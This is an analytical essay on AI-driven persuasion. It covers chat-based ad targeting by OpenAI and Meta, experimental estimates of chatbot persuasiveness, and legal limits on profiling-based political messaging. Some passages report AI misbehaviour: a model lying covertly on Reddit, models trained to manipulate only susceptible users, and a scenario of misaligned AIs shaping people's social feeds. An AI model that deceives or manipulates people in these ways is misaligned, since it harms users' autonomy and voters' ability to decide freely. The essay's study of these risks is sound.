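OpenAI began showing ads to some American ChatGPT users in February 2026. The ads were available in more than 40 countries when OpenAI published *Expanding access to AI with ChatGPT Ads*. Only adults on the free and low-cost Go plans see them. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) gives the example of someone who researches recipes and then sees an ad for meal kits.

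ChatGPT chooses ads based on the current conversation, the ad itself and the advertiser's targeting choices, according to OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT*. If ad personalization is on, it can also use past chats, memory and the person's earlier responses to ads. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* says that memory can include information from uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail, depending on the plan and region. Users can turn ad personalization off, but they will still see ads that match their current conversation.

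Reports differ on whether ChatGPT ads use memory, probably because the rules depend on the country. *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported in late August that the ads drew on the current conversation and not on past chats or memories. This is consistent with OpenAI's rules for Europe, where ads were just arriving. OpenAI says that personalized ads are not initially available in the European Economic Area or Switzerland. Digiday reports that OpenAI's EU privacy policy requires a user's consent before the company personalizes ads with past chats, memory and data from advertisers.

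OpenAI says it shows no ads near conversations about health, mental health or politics, and none in temporary chats or on accounts it believes belong to minors. It doesn't accept political ads. Advertisers receive only totals, such as the number of views and clicks, and never see people's chats or memories.

These rules limit where ads appear and what advertisers learn, but leave unclear whether a past chat about insomnia, for example, could help select a mattress ad in a later chat about furniture. On the help page, OpenAI lists past chats among the information it can use to personalize ads, but doesn't say it excludes chats on sensitive topics.

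The company also promises that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers. Ads come from a separate system and appear below the answer with a label, and by default the chatbot can't see them. This is closer to the placement conditions in the book experiments than to the persuasion conditions, so the 61.2% doesn't estimate how well ads in ChatGPT work, though it is a reason to care whether companies keep such promises. Salvi and colleagues point out that outsiders can't easily check an assistant's objectives without access to its instructions and logs.

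There is little public evidence on whether memory makes the ads more effective. In a March 2026 update, OpenAI reported that few people dismissed the ads, that the ads were becoming more relevant and that they had no effect on its measures of consumer trust. It did not compare ads chosen using memory with ads chosen from the current conversation alone.

### How Meta uses chats to choose ads

In October 2025, Meta (2025) announced that from December 16 it would use people's interactions with its AI features to personalize content and ads on its platforms. Someone who asks its assistant, Meta AI, about running shoes might later see ads for them on Facebook or Instagram. Meta AI had more than a billion monthly users at the time of the announcement.

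Meta's users can adjust their ad preferences, but they can't opt out of having their AI chats used to personalize ads, according to *Meta will use users' AI chatbot conversations to personalize ads* (Nusca, 2025). The initial rollout left out Britain, the European Union and South Korea, which have stricter privacy rules, according to *Meta will use your AI chats to target ads* (Tom's Guide).

Meta has promised not to target ads using conversations about religious or philosophical beliefs, political views, sexual orientation, health, racial or ethnic origin, or trade union membership, according to PPC Land's *Meta plans to use AI chat data for ad targeting starting December*. The list covers some of the attributes that researchers have used to tailor political messages, such as party and religion.

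But a system that leaves out conversations about a topic could still infer the same information from other conversations. Facebook Likes were enough to distinguish Democrats from Republicans fairly well, and months of chats about music, food and travel might reveal at least as much. Companies other than OpenAI and Meta may also use chats to choose ads, and they may exclude different topics.

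## What would personalized persuasion do at the scale of a society?

A company or campaign could run persuasive conversations with millions of people at once, and a change of opinion too small for any of them to notice could still decide a close election. How likely this is depends mostly on how many people would take part, and much less on whether the model has a profile of them.

### The argument for concern

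Each political chat with a model in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) cost about five cents in computing. At that price, one chat with each of 130 million Americans would cost $6.5 million, not counting the cost of getting them to reply.

*Artificial Influence* (2023) makes an early case that public opinion could change quickly, because a persuader who can address millions of people directly doesn't have to wait for opinions to spread from person to person. It also predicts that AI systems that have relationships with their users will be effective political advertisers and need almost no human staff. To show that personal messages work best, it cites figures on what customers say they want from companies, which is weak evidence about politics. *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* (2024) reviewed three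 studies that measured how targeted messages affect attitudes, and none found a significant advantage over untargeted messages.

Private messages are also hard to check. Journalists and rival candidates can answer a television ad because they can watch it too. If a model writes a different message for each of a million people, each person sees only their own, and false claims or contradictory promises may go unchallenged.

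A system that talks to many people can keep testing what persuades them. In a large study by Hackenburg and colleagues, using a reward model to pick replies made open models 2.32 percentage points more persuasive, more than five times the average gain from using a profile of the person. This method raised a small Llama model's effect from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o, which is much larger. The researchers worry about powerful companies with the best training methods and about extremists who could train a small model without any developer's safeguards. They estimate that a model combining the most persuasive settings they tested would move opinions by 15.9 points, and that about 30% of its factual claims would be inaccurate.

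Who controls the models also matters. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) warns that people increasingly treat AI systems as authorities on politics, so anyone who gained control of such a system could quickly run a mass campaign aimed at particular groups. Researchers who tested models against elite debaters concluded that the open question is "how, where, and on whose behalf this capability will be exercised" (quoted in the newsletter Import AI, 2026).

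People may use the same assistant for months or years. The 2025 study by Chen and colleagues tested only single conversations, but the researchers expect chatbots to become more persuasive as users come to trust them. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* describes a more extreme case, in which an AI influences a person's friends and news feed as well as the person. It expresses doubt that the truth, or a rival AI arguing the other side, would reliably undo that influence.

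### The argument for doubt

Skeptics mostly accept the experiments but doubt that many people would listen. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, says that being persuasive is easier than getting someone's attention. *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* criticizes research on digital persuasion for measuring the effect per person while neglecting how many people see the content. Nyhan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*, expect most people to keep consuming little political news, however much of it AI produces.

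Studies with paid participants also tend to make persuasion look more effective than it would be outside the study, because participants have agreed to read what the researchers show them, while a voter can ignore a text or close a window. In a 2025 study, Chen and colleagues asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners what share of a video ad's effect in a survey would remain if the ad ran on YouTube. The median answer was 14%, but the answers ranged from 1% to 60%, so even the experts were largely guessing.

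If two opposing campaigns with equally good models reach the same voters, most of their effects should cancel out. That protection is weaker when only one side reaches a voter, or when one company controls the assistant that the voter trusts.

Opinions also tend to drift back. The table shows how much of the original effect remained when researchers contacted people again.

| Conversation | Time since | Share of effect left |
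|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o on British politics | One month | 36–42% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet on immigration, average of three questions | Five weeks | 57% |
| Several models on British policy, in the expert-persuader study | Five to ten months | 15% |

Persuasion without AI also fades. In the immigration experiment, a video of a teacher talking about his undocumented students kept 56% of its effect over the same five weeks. Some effects last longer. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026) cites an experiment by Costello, Pennycook and Rand in which conversations with GPT-4 reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20%, and the reduction was still there two months later.

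Regular conversations could offset some of the fading. Suppose someone talks to a persuasive assistant once a month, each conversation has the same effect, and 40% of what remains survives each month. Just before the next conversation, the accumulated effect approaches

0.4 + 0.4² + 0.4³ + … = 0.4 / (1 − 0.4) ≈ 0.67

so the person would keep about two-thirds of one conversation's effect for as long as the conversations continued. That is probably too high, because repeating an argument is unlikely to work as well every time.

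### From one conversation to a population

These considerations can go into one calculation:

Lasting shift = effect per conversation × share reached × share who stay × share of effect that lasts

The models in the large conversation study moved opinions by 8.5 points without a profile, and adding a profile raised that by 0.43, to 8.93. About 40% of the effect remains after a month. The other two factors depend on how the persuader reaches people.

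In 2025, Chen and colleagues ran ads on Meta that offered people a dollar to chat with a political chatbot. Of the 8,253 people who saw the ad, 73 (0.9%) wrote at least two messages. Campaigns can also reach people by text. A partner at Vector Political, which sells AI texting to campaigns, told NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) that 5% to 10% of people respond and that 10% to 20% of those exchange ten or more texts. By those figures, 0.5% to 2% of recipients have a conversation that long.

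Voters can also go to the AI themselves. Higher Ground Labs' *A debrief from Higher Ground's California Primary AI Debrief* (2026) reports a poll in which 15% of voters said they planned to use a chatbot to learn about candidates.

The table shows the resulting shift in average opinion across the whole population after a month, in percentage points.

| Route | Share reached | Share who stay | Shift due to tailoring | Total shift |
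|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ad offering $1 for a chat | 50% (assumed) | 0.9% (measured) | 0.0008 | 0.016 |
| Campaign texts | 50% (assumed) | 0.5–2% (seller's figures) | 0.0004–0.0017 | 0.009–0.036 |
| Assistant that voters consult | 15% (stated plans) | 100% (assumed) | 0.026 | 0.54 |

The last row describes a hypothetical case in which every voter who consults an assistant gets one that argues for the same side as hard as the models in the experiments did. All three rows assume that the conversations work as well on ordinary voters as on paid participants. If ordinary voters showed only 14% of the effect, as the median expert guessed for video ads, the 0.54 points would shrink to less than 0.08.

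The share of people who have the conversation matters most by far. Moving the same conversation from campaign texts to an assistant that people already consult makes the totals 15 to 60 times as large. If the effect never faded, the totals would be 2.5 times as large. Removing the profile lowers every total by only about 5%. Even if tailoring added 6 points per conversation, roughly the central estimate from the original debates, the totals would rise by only about 60%.

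Tailoring might matter more if it helped get people's attention. A message that mentions the one issue a voter cares about may get more replies than a generic one, and an assistant that remembers its users may keep them talking longer. If tailoring raised the share of people who stay from 1% to 1.5%, the total shift would grow by half, ten times the gain from more persuasive arguments. The large experiments on tailoring can't measure this, because they paid people to take part.

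### Models against campaign ads

In two experiments, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that chatbots were about as persuasive as videos made by people. The first compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the teacher's three-minute video, and the second compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with real campaign ads lasting 30 to 60 seconds.

Three members of the same team, all at Yale, got a different result with newer models. Their 2026 paper covers 19,145 participants and seven models. The first of its two experiments, from August 2025, tested Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 and Grok 4 without a profile of the person. The table shows how many percentage points each treatment added to the share of people who supported its position.

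| Issue | Models | Campaign ad |
|---|---|---|
| Lower college tuition for undocumented immigrants | 20.3 | 13.5 |
| Opposition to a $15 minimum wage | 13.6 | 5.9 |

The immigration comparison is stronger because the researchers randomly assigned people to a chatbot or an ad. A technical fault replaced the minimum wage ad with a blank page, so they estimated that ad's effect from the 2025 data, adjusting for differences between the two groups of participants.

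People also spent more time with the chatbots than with the ads. A typical conversation contained 614 words from the model and 68 from the participant, which take several minutes to read and type, while the ads lasted a minute at most. So the experiment doesn't show that a chatbot persuades more per minute of attention. The researchers measured opinions only immediately afterward.

The second experiment, in November 2025, had models argue against each person's existing view. Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised support for its side by 18.7 points, GPT-5 by 15.6, Gemini 3 by 14.7 and Grok 4 by 11.8. Telling models to rely on information gave no overall advantage in either experiment, unlike in the study by Hackenburg and colleagues. That instruction nearly halved GPT-5's effect, from 20.4 to 11.0 points, although it seemed to help Claude and Grok. Some models may therefore persuade for reasons other than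 the number of facts they give.

A chatbot can be more persuasive than an ad and still cost more per persuaded voter. The 2025 study put that cost at $48 to $74 for chatbots and $100 for ads, but the researchers assumed that ads would keep only 1% of their survey effect in the real world, the lowest of the experts' guesses, and that chatbots would keep all of theirs. With the median guess of 14%, ads would cost about $7 per persuaded voter. The researchers acknowledge that they may have overstated how well chatbots work outside a survey.

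Ads can also reach more people than a survey platform can. The researchers estimated that if half of American adults saw their Meta ad, it would produce about 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 votes. Prolific, the survey platform, has only about 110,000 active users in the United States, so talking to all of them would produce about 5,500 votes.

### What campaigns and governments have done

American campaigns began using persuasive chatbots in the 2026 midterm elections. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, whose campaign used chatbots to text voters even though he called himself "personally pretty against AI." These chatbots can hold thousands of conversations a day. They use campaign-approved material to answer questions, record what each voter cares about, and sometimes try to change the voter's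 mind.

These systems tailor their replies mainly to what people say. According to NPR, a person nearly always writes and sends the first text, and the AI takes over if the voter answers. Campaigns then use what they learn about voters to shape later messages. Vector Political said it had sent 2.5 million texts in 2026 and held 20,000 to 30,000 conversations. Another company, Convos, worked with 10 campaigns in 2025 and was about halfway to its target of 100 for 2026.

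Personalized persuasion was still a minor use of AI in politics. In AAPC's *2026 Member Survey* (2026) of American political consultants, 38% named drafting proposals and internal documents among the most valuable ways AI had helped them. Only 20% named writing emails, texts or fundraising appeals, down from 26% a year earlier.

Governments have mostly used models to produce more propaganda. According to SEE Check, state-backed campaigns, including Russian ones, use AI to write faster, translate and flood websites with content. None of these uses requires a profile of the reader. The UK AI Security Institute says there is little evidence so far of anyone using conversational AI for malicious persuasion at scale, but that this may change.

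### Are the real-world effects missing?

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that if models were as persuasive in the world as they are in experiments, the effects should be visible by now. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated ads in the midterms, and Republicans accounted for about 90% of that spending. If the ads had worked, he reasons, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted, but the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

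He also points to a campaign that used chatbots to text voters. Only 1.7% of the people it targeted responded, and only 10% to 20% of those kept talking for an hour or more. In OpenAI's first report on foreign influence operations that used its models, none of the five operations scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such content spreads. Many had the model write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

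Tadepalli blames the experiments, which he calls "easy-mode persuasion." The participants have volunteered their attention, may not hold their views strongly, and tend to trust the AI by default.

The election results are weak evidence for this argument. The $187 million went to ads made with AI, so it is little evidence about the effects of conversations or tailoring. Polls taken late in a campaign would also already include voters whom the ads had persuaded. Most importantly, under the calculation above, campaign texts would shift average opinion by at most a few hundredths of a point, even if models are as persuasive as the experiments suggest. That shift would be too small to detect in an election where the polls were wrong by four points.

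The foreign operations are similarly limited as evidence. They mostly failed to find an audience, so they don't show what would have happened if people had listened. OpenAI's first report is also from 2024, before the models that beat campaign ads existed.

Some evidence of persuasion comes from outside paid surveys. Linch considers the covert experiment on Reddit more realistic than a laboratory study, partly because the model lied so readily. The model's accounts ranked around the 98th percentile of the forum's users at changing minds. But people on that forum had asked others to challenge their views, so the model didn't have to get their attention first. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that AI conversations can also lead people to sign real petitions, which goes further than changing an answer on a rating scale.

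Linch agrees with Tadepalli on the main point and gives more weight to the apparent lack of real-world effects than to the experiments. He ranks current AI's persuasiveness between an ordinary person's and a typical professional's, using a broad definition of persuasion that includes building relationships and attracting attention. That ranking is compatible with models winning nearly every timed conversation. These abilities gave no party an obvious advantage in the midterms, but the midterms were barely a test of what would happen if a widely used assistant took sides.

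### Health and charity appeals

The same limits apply when the cause is good. Simon suggests that persuasive AI could help people quit smoking or give up harmful conspiracy theories. In *Deep canvassing with automated conversational agents*, Offer-Westort, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a social media chatbot meant to reduce prejudice against transgender people, as an alternative to door-to-door canvassing, which is expensive and can't reach everyone. A chatbot like this still has to persuade people to start a conversation.

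Suppose a clinic texts 100,000 patients about a vaccine and 1% of them have a full conversation with its chatbot. If the conversation raises their chance of getting vaccinated by 8.93 percentage points and 40% of that effect lasts until they can get an appointment, the clinic gains about 36 vaccinations. A chatbot on the page where patients book appointments could reach many more people, just as an assistant reaches more voters than a campaign's texts do.

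Even those 36 vaccinations depend on people doing what they say they will. *AutoSynthesis* (2026), a project that automates pooling research results, lists a study in which people had a conversation about the HPV vaccine. The study measured their stated likelihood of vaccination immediately afterward, which is weak evidence of how many went to a clinic.

Charity appeals let researchers measure real donations. In the expert-persuader study, models raised more for Save the Children than professional canvassers did, but participants were donating from a £1 bonus. Linch objects that people may decide differently about larger gifts. For the same reason, we should also be cautious about treating the result as evidence that models could talk people out of their savings.

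### Which harms need a profile?

Much of the danger would remain if models had no information about the people they talked to. In the calculation above, a model without a profile of the user has about 95% of the effect of a model with one. A company could still make its assistant favor the same candidate with every user. A persuasive model could spread false claims to everyone, and propagandists could fill websites with generic articles.

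Other harms depend on tailoring, even if it hardly changes the average effect. A candidate who makes contradictory promises to different voters has to know which promise each of them wants to hear. A fraudster who can identify lonely or confused people can target only them, which makes the fraud more profitable and harder to notice. A small average effect doesn't rule out serious harm to a few people. The experiments with simulated users showed that a model can learn to manipulate a susceptible 2% while behaving well with the rest. If it moved those people by 20 points and nobody else, the average would rise by only 0.4 points, about the same as the gain from tailoring in the large conversation study.

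Profiles can also cause harm without persuading anyone. A campaign chatbot that records thousands of voters' worries creates a sensitive database that someone could leak, sell or use for another purpose.

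## Which laws and company rules limit persuasion based on profiles?

Suppose a European political party is campaigning for a fuel tax, and a voter is discussing the tax with the party's chatbot. She says she can't talk on Sunday morning because of choir, and asks whether the tax would start before her next payday. The chatbot infers that she is religious and short of money, so it argues that people have a duty to care for creation and points out that low earners would get a rebate. The rebate is real, and nothing else the chatbot has told her is false.

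Whether the party has broken the law depends on where the voter lives and on which inference the chatbot used. The European Union's detailed rules treat inferences about religion differently from inferences about money.

| EU law | Inferred religion | Inferred lack of money |
|---|---|---|
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Sensitive data, which usually requires explicit consent | Ordinary personal data, which still needs a legal basis |
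| Political advertising regulation | Profiling banned, even with consent | Allowed with separate, explicit consent |
| Digital Services Act | Online platforms may not use it to profile people for ads | Allowed for adults |
| AI Act, ban on exploiting vulnerabilities | Relevant if she belongs to a religious minority | Relevant if she is, for example, in extreme poverty |

### Inferring religion and money troubles

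The GDPR, the EU's main privacy law, defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their economic situation or interests. A chatbot's guesses about its user probably fit that definition. In the SCHUFA case (2023), the EU's Court of Justice treated a German credit score as profiling because it used the behavior of similar people to predict whether someone would repay a loan. A model that guesses someone's finances from a remark about payday does something comparable.

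The GDPR lists religious belief as a special category of data, along with political opinions, health, ethnic origin and sexual orientation. An organization needs an exception to process such data, and the most relevant one here is explicit consent. Another exception lets nonprofit political bodies process data about their members, former members and regular contacts, but it doesn't cover a voter who has just answered a text. Lack of money isn't on the list, so the party could use that information on a weaker legal basis.

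The party probably can't defend itself by arguing that the voter never said she was religious. In a Lithuanian case from 2022, the Court of Justice held that publishing the name of an official's partner could indirectly reveal the official's sexual orientation, and that this was enough to make the name sensitive data. In *Meta Platforms* (2023), the court added that the protection applies whether or not the revealed information is correct and whether or not the company was trying to obtain it. So the party could be liable even if the voter is an atheist.

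Proving that the chatbot inferred a person's religion is hard because a language model may never record the inference. A company that buys advertising data, by contrast, has a database with a column for religion. Investigators could check the model's instructions and logs, or rerun the conversation with the remark about choir changed to one about football practice. If the model's argument no longer mentions a duty to care for creation, the remark about choir probably led to that appeal. Anyone outside the campaign would need access to the system to run this test.

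### Is a chatbot's reply an advertisement?

The most specific rules are in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/900 on the transparency and targeting of political advertising* (2024). They have applied in full since October 10, 2025, according to the European Commission's *Transparency and targeting of political advertising*. But they cover a chatbot's reply only if it is a political advertisement.

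The regulation's definition includes preparing or delivering a message "by any means" on behalf of a political actor, if people normally pay for that service or the actor does the work itself. A party's chatbot seems to fit this definition. The message doesn't have to be about an election, because almost anything a party communicates counts unless it is purely private or commercial.

An introductory passage in the regulation does exempt information that people share through message services or telephone calls, as long as no political advertising service is involved. But this exemption concerns the transparency rules, such as labels that name the sponsor. The separate chapter on targeting also covers work that a party does in-house. The European Commission's consultation draft, *Guidance to support the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2024/900* (2025), confirms that the targeting rules apply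 when political actors do the targeting themselves. The final version, *Guidelines to support the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2024/900* (2025), specifies that in-house activities without targeting trigger no duties under the targeting chapter, according to the European Partnership for Democracy's *TTPA Cheatsheet* (2026).

A party that hires a vendor to run its chatbot may face more duties than one that builds its own. If the vendor's model writes the messages, the vendor is probably providing a political advertising service, so the exemption for private messages would not apply. The draft guidance exempts suppliers with no influence over content, such as printers and website security firms, but a company whose software writes the messages would struggle to claim that exemption.

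Tailoring a reply may not count as targeting. The regulation defines targeting as using personal data to address an advertisement "only to a specific person or group of persons", or to exclude them. The party could argue that its chatbot answers everyone who writes to it, so the voter's data affected what the chatbot wrote but not who received it.

I think the regulation's exemption for newsletters undermines this argument. A party may send newsletters to members and subscribers without following the targeting rules, but only if it doesn't process personal data to "further select the recipients and the messages they receive". That wording suggests that choosing different messages for different people is a form of targeting. But no court has settled this point for chatbots. The chapter also applies only to "online" advertising, and the regulation doesn't define "online". A chat window on the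 party's website is clearly online, but an ordinary text message might not be.

### What consent would allow

If the targeting rules apply, the party must meet three conditions. It must have collected the data from the voter herself, she must have explicitly consented to its use specifically for political advertising, and the targeting must not involve profiling based on special categories of data. The last condition has no exception for consent, so the party could not profile her by religion even if she had ticked a box allowing it to use everything she wrote.

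With her explicit consent, though, the party could probably use what she told it about her finances. But if she only asked about payday and the model inferred that she was short of money, it isn't clear whether that inference counts as data "collected" from her. If it doesn't, the party can't use it even with her consent.

The party would also have to tell her which kinds of personal data it used, the logic of the targeting and how it used AI. That requirement makes sense for an ad that stays on a screen, but in a conversation of ten replies, each of which may draw on something she has just written, the party would have to either interrupt constantly to explain or give a general explanation at the start.

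It is also hard to say when an ordinary answer becomes profiling. If the voter had written "I'm a Catholic, so what does the Church think of this tax?", a useful reply would have to mention her religion. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, is responsible for guidelines on the targeting rules. In a discussion paper for an event in March 2026, the EDPB (2026) asked how companies separate permissible personalization from prohibited profiling. Participants answered that the boundary was unclear, according to the EDPB's *Report on stakeholder event on processing of personal data* (2026). Several speakers said that political targeting increasingly relies on values and personality traits inferred from how people write or what they buy. The EDPB was still drafting its guidelines at that point.

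The Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, adds little in this case because a party that texts voters or runs a chatbot on its own site is not a platform. The act bars platforms from showing people ads based on profiling with special categories of data, and from showing minors ads based on any profiling. The first rule would apply if the party bought an ad on a social network and the network used people's religion to choose who saw it. The act also bars platforms from using interface designs that trick or pressure users.

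### The AI Act's ban on manipulation

Article 5 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, bans certain uses outright. One ban covers systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. To apply it to the party's chatbot, a regulator would have to show that:

- the chatbot used one of those techniques;
- the technique had the aim or effect of distorting the voter's behavior by appreciably impairing her ability to make an informed decision;
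- she made a decision that she would not otherwise have made;
- the decision caused, or was reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to her or someone else.

The *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, from February 2025, explain how the Commission interprets these conditions. They list "personalised manipulation" as a manipulative technique, in which a system uses someone's personal data to tailor highly persuasive messages and influences them to the point of significant harm. But they exclude lawful persuasion, which they describe as transparent, accurate and respectful of a person's ability to decide. The party's chatbot gave accurate information but didn't reveal that it had tailored its argument. That secrecy counts against it, but it is hard to call a true statement about a rebate manipulative.

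Proving the effect on her decision would also be difficult. Tailoring adds so little to a model's average effect that a regulator could rarely show it changed any one person's mind. The guidelines make this somewhat easier by letting regulators use evidence that a technique is capable of distorting behavior. Regulators are generally supposed to consider an average member of the targeted group, but they can consider the specific individual when manipulation is highly tailored. This exception matters for systems that manipulate only susceptible users, like those Williams and colleagues trained, because the average user would not be manipulated.

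The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* points out that the ban can apply even if no one intended the manipulation. The Commission's guidelines mention systems that learn manipulative techniques from their training data or from human feedback. A company can still defend itself if the behavior was incidental and the company had taken appropriate steps to prevent harm.

The party's strongest defense is that the law requires significant harm. In its guidelines, the European Commission lists physical, psychological, financial and economic harm, and considers how severe and lasting the harm is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. Voting for a party because of a well-chosen argument isn't any of these harms. Even if the tax later cost the voter money, her single vote would almost certainly not have caused it. The Commission recognizes that individual harms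 can add up to wider social ones, but it doesn't treat a distorted election as enough on its own. The case against the party would be much stronger if the same chatbot had persuaded her to donate her rent money.

### The ban on exploiting vulnerabilities

A second ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or "a specific social or economic situation". A regulator doesn't have to prove that the system impaired the person's ability to make an informed decision, because people in these groups are presumed to be less able to protect themselves. The other requirements, including significant harm, are similar to those of the first ban.

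Being short of money before payday is probably not specific enough to count. The guidelines give extreme poverty as an example, and say that temporary unemployment or heavy debt may also count. Religion counts only if the voter belongs to a religious minority, so the same message might exploit a vulnerability in one country but not in another. Loneliness is not covered because anyone can experience it, although exploiting it might violate the first ban. This gap matters for chatbots because people confide in them so much.

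These bans are much better suited to fraud and predatory selling than to politics. If the party's chatbot instead worked for a lender, it might use the voter's remark about payday to sell her a ruinous loan. The guidelines describe a similar case, in which an algorithm targets ads for predatory financial products at people in low-income postal codes who are in serious financial difficulty. The vulnerability in that case is specific, and the financial harm is obvious.

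A company that breaks either ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission thinks authorities should interpret the bans narrowly because the fines are so large. The European Union left both bans unchanged when it amended the AI Act in 2026, though it added new bans on sexual deepfakes and child sexual abuse material.

### Disclosure and high-risk systems

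Two other parts of the AI Act avoid the problem of proving harm. One requires companies to design chatbots so that people know they are talking to an AI, unless this is obvious. This duty has applied since August 2, 2026. The 2026 amendment postponed other parts of the act but not this one, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*. If the party's chatbot posed as a human volunteer, it would be breaking this rule. But the rule doesn't require a chatbot to disclose that it has inferred someone's religion, or that it is trying to change their vote. (Whether such disclosures would protect anyone is a separate question.)

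The act also requires labels on some AI-generated text published to inform the public about matters of public interest. This requirement is unlikely to apply to a private reply, which is not published.

The other part is the AI Act's list of high-risk systems, which includes AI systems intended to influence the outcome of an election or how people vote. It excludes tools that voters never deal with directly, such as software for planning a canvassing route. A party's persuasive chatbot fits this description almost exactly. The duties for high-risk systems include risk management, documentation and human oversight. They were due to begin in August 2026, but the amendment delayed them until December 2, 2027, as Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* explains.

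After that date, the rules will regulate how a party builds and supervises its chatbot but will not ban tailored arguments. A party that builds its chatbot on a general-purpose model may take over the legal role of provider, which carries most of the duties. The model's developer must then supply technical documentation and information about known failures, unless it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. The Commission has published draft guidelines on which systems are high-risk and on the disclosure duties, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*.

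### If the voter asks her own assistant

Now suppose the voter discusses the tax with a general-purpose assistant that remembers her finances and her choir. If the assistant argues for the tax, most of the specific rules on political persuasion no longer apply. The company that runs it isn't a political actor, so its replies count as political advertising only if they are both likely and designed to influence a vote. The regulation requires signs of that design, such as who sponsored the message and when it appeared. An assistant that favors the tax because of some accident of training would fall outside both the regulation and the high-risk category, because nobody intended it to influence votes.

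The GDPR would still limit how the company uses information about her religion, and the bans on manipulation would apply if it caused significant harm. But the EU's strictest rules cover campaign texts, and an assistant that voters already consult could shift opinion far more than those texts could.

### The United States

If the voter lived in the United States, the party would face far fewer restrictions. The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive practices, but only in commerce. In 2019, it found that Cambridge Analytica had deceived Facebook users by telling them that its quiz app would not collect identifying information. The case was about how the company obtained data and didn't depend on whether it had tried to influence a vote. The commission could more easily act against a shopping chatbot that lied about a product to suit a customer's worries than against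 a party's chatbot that made a political argument.

California's privacy law treats religious beliefs as sensitive information and counts inferences about people as personal information. But it applies to for-profit businesses, so it doesn't cover campaign committees. A company that runs chatbots for campaigns may have duties of its own.

A California law in force since 2019 bans using a bot to communicate with someone online with the intent to mislead them about its artificial identity, in order to deceive them and influence a purchase or a vote. Telling the person that they are talking to a bot removes the liability. The law doesn't mention profiles, and it may not cover ordinary text messages, because its definition of "online" covers websites and apps. California has since added rules for companion chatbots, but those focus on disclosure and the risk of suicide.

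The First Amendment would make stricter rules hard to defend. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that barred drug companies from using records of each doctor's prescriptions for marketing. Sales representatives had used these records to tailor their pitches to each doctor. The court held that a state can't restrict speech because it finds the speech too persuasive. Political speech has stronger protection than drug marketing.

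This doesn't rule out all regulation. The Supreme Court has often upheld laws that make campaigns disclose who paid for an ad, and the government can punish fraud. A privacy law that limits what everyone does with sensitive data would be easier to defend than a law aimed at persuasion. But a ban on fitting a truthful political argument to a voter's religion, like the one in the EU's regulation, would probably not survive in an American court.

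### Britain and China

British data protection law still resembles the GDPR. An exception lets registered political parties process data about people's political opinions for campaigning, but it doesn't cover religion, so a party would normally need a voter's explicit consent to infer their religion. Britain also requires digital campaign material to carry the name of whoever is behind it, but this rule covers published material, so it is hard to apply to a private conversation.

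China regulates commercial profiling. Its Personal Information Protection Law (2021) treats religious belief and financial accounts as sensitive and requires separate consent to use them. Companies that use automated decisions for marketing must also offer an option that isn't based on personal characteristics. Rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, let users turn off personalized recommendations and delete the labels a service has attached to them. These rules do little to limit the state's use of profiles.

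### What AI companies prohibit

Companies can forbid things that governments can't or don't. A party in Ohio that builds its chatbot on a commercial model has to follow the developer's usage policy, and the First Amendment doesn't give it a right to use the model.

OpenAI has restricted political uses for years. Its October 2025 usage policies prohibited political campaigning and lobbying, which would rule out the party's chatbot whether or not it tailored its arguments. In early 2025, the Model Spec, OpenAI's description of how its models should behave, allowed general persuasive political content but not content that exploits the characteristics of a particular person or group to manipulate their political views. That rule would allow a speech in favor of the tax but might not allow the reply tailored to the voter.

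In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks tracked under its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how the company tests models for severe dangers. Persuasion had been one of four tracked categories since 2023. OpenAI said it would instead deal with persuasion through the Model Spec, its restrictions on political campaigning and its investigations of misuse.

Google DeepMind did the opposite five months later, adding harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. The new threshold covers models that someone could misuse to change beliefs and behavior systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations, causing harm on a severe scale. One tailored argument about a tax would fall far below that threshold. But it still commits the company to measuring what its models can do, and the experiments by Akbulut and colleagues are part of that work.

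The 2025 versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had no threshold for persuasion. They concentrated on weapons and on AI that automates AI research. Anthropic's usage policy had broadly prohibited campaign content, but an update that took effect in September 2025 allowed legitimate political writing and research. It still banned deceptive uses and targeting voters. Under the updated usage policy, the party could use Claude to draft a speech about the tax but not to choose arguments for individual voters.

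Companies enforce these policies themselves and can change them whenever they like. Enforcement is difficult because a single tailored reply looks much like ordinary help. A campaign can avoid the policies by running an open model on its own computers.

### Should the rules be stricter?

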